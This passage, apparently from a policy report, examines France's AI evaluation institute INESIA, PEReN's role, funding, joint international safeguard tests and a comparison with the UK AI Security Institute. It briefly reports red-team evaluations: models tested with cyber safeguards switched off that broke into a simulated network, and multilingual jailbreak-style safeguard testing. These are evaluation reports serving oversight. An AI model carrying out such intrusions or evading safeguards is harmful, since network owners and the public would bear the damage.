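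PEReN would probably have to run such a model on the public supercomputer Jean Zay, which it shares with many other users. This might be acceptable for planned research, but it could be a problem if a regulator needed an urgent answer or wanted to test every new version of a model.

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, PEReN can send it questions but cannot examine its inner workings unless the company provides access. More computing power would not change this. Without access, PEReN is limited to black-box testing, which Godinot and colleagues consider insufficient for regulation.

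## What INESIA is and what PEReN does in it

PEReN is one of several French public bodies that test AI. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, studies how attackers could exploit AI systems. LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, measures how well those systems perform, and Inria does much of the underlying research. Since 31 January 2025 these four bodies have worked together as INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle. Because INESIA is a grouping of existing bodies, it is often hard to tell which of them did a given piece of work.

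### From the proposals of 2024 to the launch

In 2024, the government's AI commission proposed a French centre for evaluating AI. That May, Inria and LNE agreed to set up an "AI Evaluation" programme and a centre for research, experiments and inspections. According to LNE's *AI* (2024), the two organisations wanted the centre's methods to help put the EU AI Act into practice. LNE announced the agreement on 23 May, the day after an international AI summit in Seoul ended. *The AI Race* (2025), by the lawyer De Giovanni, describes INESIA's opening as fulfilling commitments that France made at that summit.

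Before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, the think tank Institut Montaigne called for a new authority in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, arguing that France lacked an indispensable tool of governance. Its main task would be to evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced AI, and it would also help companies manage those risks. The government took up the idea of evaluation but gave the work to existing bodies.

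Clara Chappaz, the minister then responsible for AI, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025, six days before the summit week began. Inria and LNE, both members of INESIA, give this date, but ActuIA, a French AI news site, places the announcement in February, and Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) links it to the opening of the summit week.

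The government dossier *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, called INESIA "une première en Europe" (a first in Europe). The United Kingdom had set up its own institute in 2023, so the claim can only hold for the European Union. France had joined the international network of AI safety institutes before INESIA existed. Almost two months before INESIA's launch, Guillaume Avrin, then the national AI coordinator, wrote in ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024* (2024) that France was the only EU member state in the network and therefore had an AI safety institute.

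### Two steering bodies and four members

The SGDSN, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat, steers INESIA together with the DGE, which has the very different job of helping French companies grow. During the 2024 Olympics, for example, the SGDSN worked on cybersecurity, the protection of official communications and the detection of foreign interference online.

Two of INESIA's members belong to the bodies that steer it, ANSSI to the SGDSN and PEReN to the DGE. Inria and LNE are separate public establishments. The DGE therefore both pays PEReN's staff and steers the institute they work in. This could become awkward if INESIA had to publish a poor result for a French company's model, because the DGE has an interest in that company's success.

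INESIA's members bring different skills. LNE has more than 15 years' experience of measuring AI systems and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations, covering language, images and robots, according to LNE (2025). Inria has research teams and links with universities. ANSSI knows how attackers work. PEReN brings its experimentation power and its experience of studying companies' services from the outside.

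### Who speaks for INESIA

Fabien Le Voyer, director of Inria's AI programme, explained in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that INESIA has no legal personality. It cannot employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name, so its members have to do both.

INESIA has no legal personality, but it could still have a head and a permanent team, as PEReN does without legal personality. In their accounts of INESIA's launch, Inria and LNE did not mention a director, staff numbers or a budget, or name PEReN's representative. LNE wrote that INESIA had support from France 2030, the state's investment plan, but gave no amount.

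Ministers and the steering bodies seem to be INESIA's most visible representatives. Chappaz inaugurated it. On 7 December 2026, Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* reported that France was promoting the expertise of its national institute, which had issued a publication that day. The article's photograph of Nicolas Roche, the head of the SGDSN, suggests that the institute was INESIA.

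### What INESIA set out to do, and PEReN's part in it

LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, making advanced models secure, and supporting regulation. Le Voyer's account is similar but adds a research programme under Inria. Neither source divides the missions among the members or gives PEReN a task of its own.

INESIA's regulatory mission sets it apart from most of its foreign counterparts. Le Voyer said INESIA would cover the whole range of systems the AI Act regulates, including many that are neither generative nor especially advanced. It would supply metrics and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15, which set requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency.

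Such protocols matter because the Act often sets a goal without specifying how to measure it. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate but sets no maximum error rate. To test software that sorts job applications, someone must decide what counts as an error, which applicants to include and whether to measure errors separately for men and women. PEReN has studied similar questions in its research on auditing algorithms for unfair treatment, which suggests that this mission would suit it well, but no such role in INESIA is documented.

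Le Voyer announced a public ranking of language models' performance in French. Testing in French would be useful because a model that does well in English may do worse in French. One of the tests would use questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam. But past papers are easy to find online, and a model trained on them could score well from memory. Le Voyer named Inria's partners as LNE, the computing agency GENCI, the national AI coordination team and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but did not name PEReN.

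PEReN's role in a security project is better documented. In February 2025, ANSSI published a joint analysis of the cyber risks of AI for the Paris summit. ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025) lists PEReN, Inria, LNE, the CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, as contributors. According to ANSSI, 19 international partners, including the German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies, also signed the English version.

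All four of INESIA's members therefore worked on the analysis. Le Voyer also said that Inria contributed, through INESIA, to a report on AI's cybersecurity risks, which was probably this one. But ANSSI led the work, two contributors were not INESIA members, and ANSSI does not specify what PEReN wrote. The analysis shows that PEReN contributed its expertise, but it is not evidence that PEReN tested a model for INESIA.

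PEReN also does work outside INESIA, sometimes with the same partners or during the same period. It has worked with Inria's RegalIA project, which started in 2020 and studies how companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. That collaboration was part of the years of bilateral work before INESIA. In 2025, after INESIA's launch, PEReN studied chatbots' sources with Arcep, not as part of INESIA.

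### Inria's research programme

On 22 September 2026, Inria announced a 13.5-million-euro research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. According to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), the programme is part of France 2030 and of Inria's role as the agency that coordinates French digital research.

The new programme, "Évaluation de l'IA", is fairly clearly connected to INESIA, although LaLIST does not mention INESIA. In 2025 Le Voyer listed among INESIA's missions a research programme that Inria would lead as a programme agency, and the new programme fits that description. Its name also translates as "AI Evaluation", the name of a programme that Inria and LNE had planned in May 2024.

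The 13.5 million euros are for Inria's programme, not for INESIA as a whole. LaLIST does not give the programme's length or say whether PEReN will receive any of the money. If the programme ran for five years, it would spend an average of 2.7 million euros a year. That would be a substantial sum for research on test methods, but a small one if the researchers also had to build a permanent testing service and buy its computing power.

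The programme was also slow to start. Inria announced it 28 months after its agreement with LNE and almost 20 months after INESIA's launch. The government could set up INESIA quickly because it did not have to create a new body, but this did not speed up research funding.

### Joint tests with other countries

INESIA represents France in the international network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. LNE counted ten institutes in early 2025, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. Le Voyer described their joint tests as a way to apply the same benchmarks to the same models and interpret the results together. Interpreting them together matters for subjects such as bias, where people from different cultures may judge an answer differently.

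The network's members held their first joint test in November 2024. In the second, in February 2025, they tested two models with freely downloadable parameters in ten languages, including French. They translated thousands of prompts on subjects such as privacy and crime to see whether the models' safeguards worked equally well in each language. Human reviewers and another language model judged the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the automated judgments did not always match the human ones.

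A third exercise, later in 2025, dealt with AI agents, which can take actions such as using software or sending messages. The participants looked at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents properly, so the results are a poor basis for ranking models.

France took part in the second and third exercises and helped to test safeguards in French, which an institute working only in English could easily overlook. Le Voyer does not say which French body carried out the joint tests. PEReN may not have run any of them, since Inria or LNE could also have done this work.

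### The strongest models of 2026

AI security reached the highest level of the French state in 2026. On 14 October President Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*). The SGDSN, one of the bodies that steer INESIA, provides the council's secretariat. In November Macron held a meeting in Paris on international AI security. Afterwards, the British government said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).

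The technical work from this period is easier to trace to individual agencies than to INESIA. Late in the year, ANSSI issued an opinion in its own name on how AI's recent advances in mathematics affect cryptography. It had already received many requests to assess products containing AI. In August, La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported that ANSSI was looking for a contractor to give a second opinion on its approach to future evaluations.

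ANSSI sought an outside review of the new method, which is a sensible check. INESIA's other members include a testing laboratory and a national research institute, and they might have been able to do the review, but ANSSI may have wanted a reviewer with no stake in the result.

Access to the strongest models has been a problem elsewhere in Europe. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026 after five months of talks, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its access does not extend to INESIA, which would need its own agreement or an invitation to share the work.

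### A network or a dedicated institute

The case for a light network rests largely on what the members already had. Le Voyer said the members had worked together on evaluation for more than a year before the launch, and Inria's agreements with the other three went back several years. A new institute would have had to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, probably including some of the members' staff. It would also have needed a new law to collect data the way PEReN can.

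However, PEReN's legal powers are harder to pool than its skills. If the ban on passing experimental data to regulators also covers INESIA's members, PEReN could share a method for testing a chatbot with LNE, but LNE would have to collect the chatbot's answers itself.

A network's members also have other work. PEReN already has to ration its help, so an urgent test of a new model for INESIA might delay a project for the CNIL or the competition authority. A dedicated team could keep people free for such tests, and a director could negotiate with AI companies and answer for the results.

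The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what a dedicated team can do with good access. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes its hardest simulated network for testing whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The network had stronger defences than an earlier one, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

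AISI tested these models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This showed what the models could do, whereas testing the public versions might only have shown how often they refused to help. PEReN could not run the same test through an ordinary public interface. Funding explains part of the difference. The British government committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI, but this was start-up money, not the institute's current annual budget, so it is not directly comparable with the 13.5 million euros for Inria's programme.

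AISI is part of a British ministry and has no separate legal personality, so INESIA's legal status is probably not its main weakness. Independent legal status doesn't guarantee access either, since ENISA has its own staff and legal personality and still needed five months to get it. France could give INESIA a named head, a small permanent team and a budget without creating a new public body. The permanent team could negotiate access and respond quickly to new models, while the existing members continue to do most of the research and measurement.

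The present arrangement seems reasonable for work on the AI Act. Test protocols for high-risk systems take time to develop and draw on LNE's experience of measurement as much as on PEReN's knowledge of algorithms. The case for a dedicated team is much stronger for the most advanced models, because companies release new versions quickly and an evaluator may need special access before each release.
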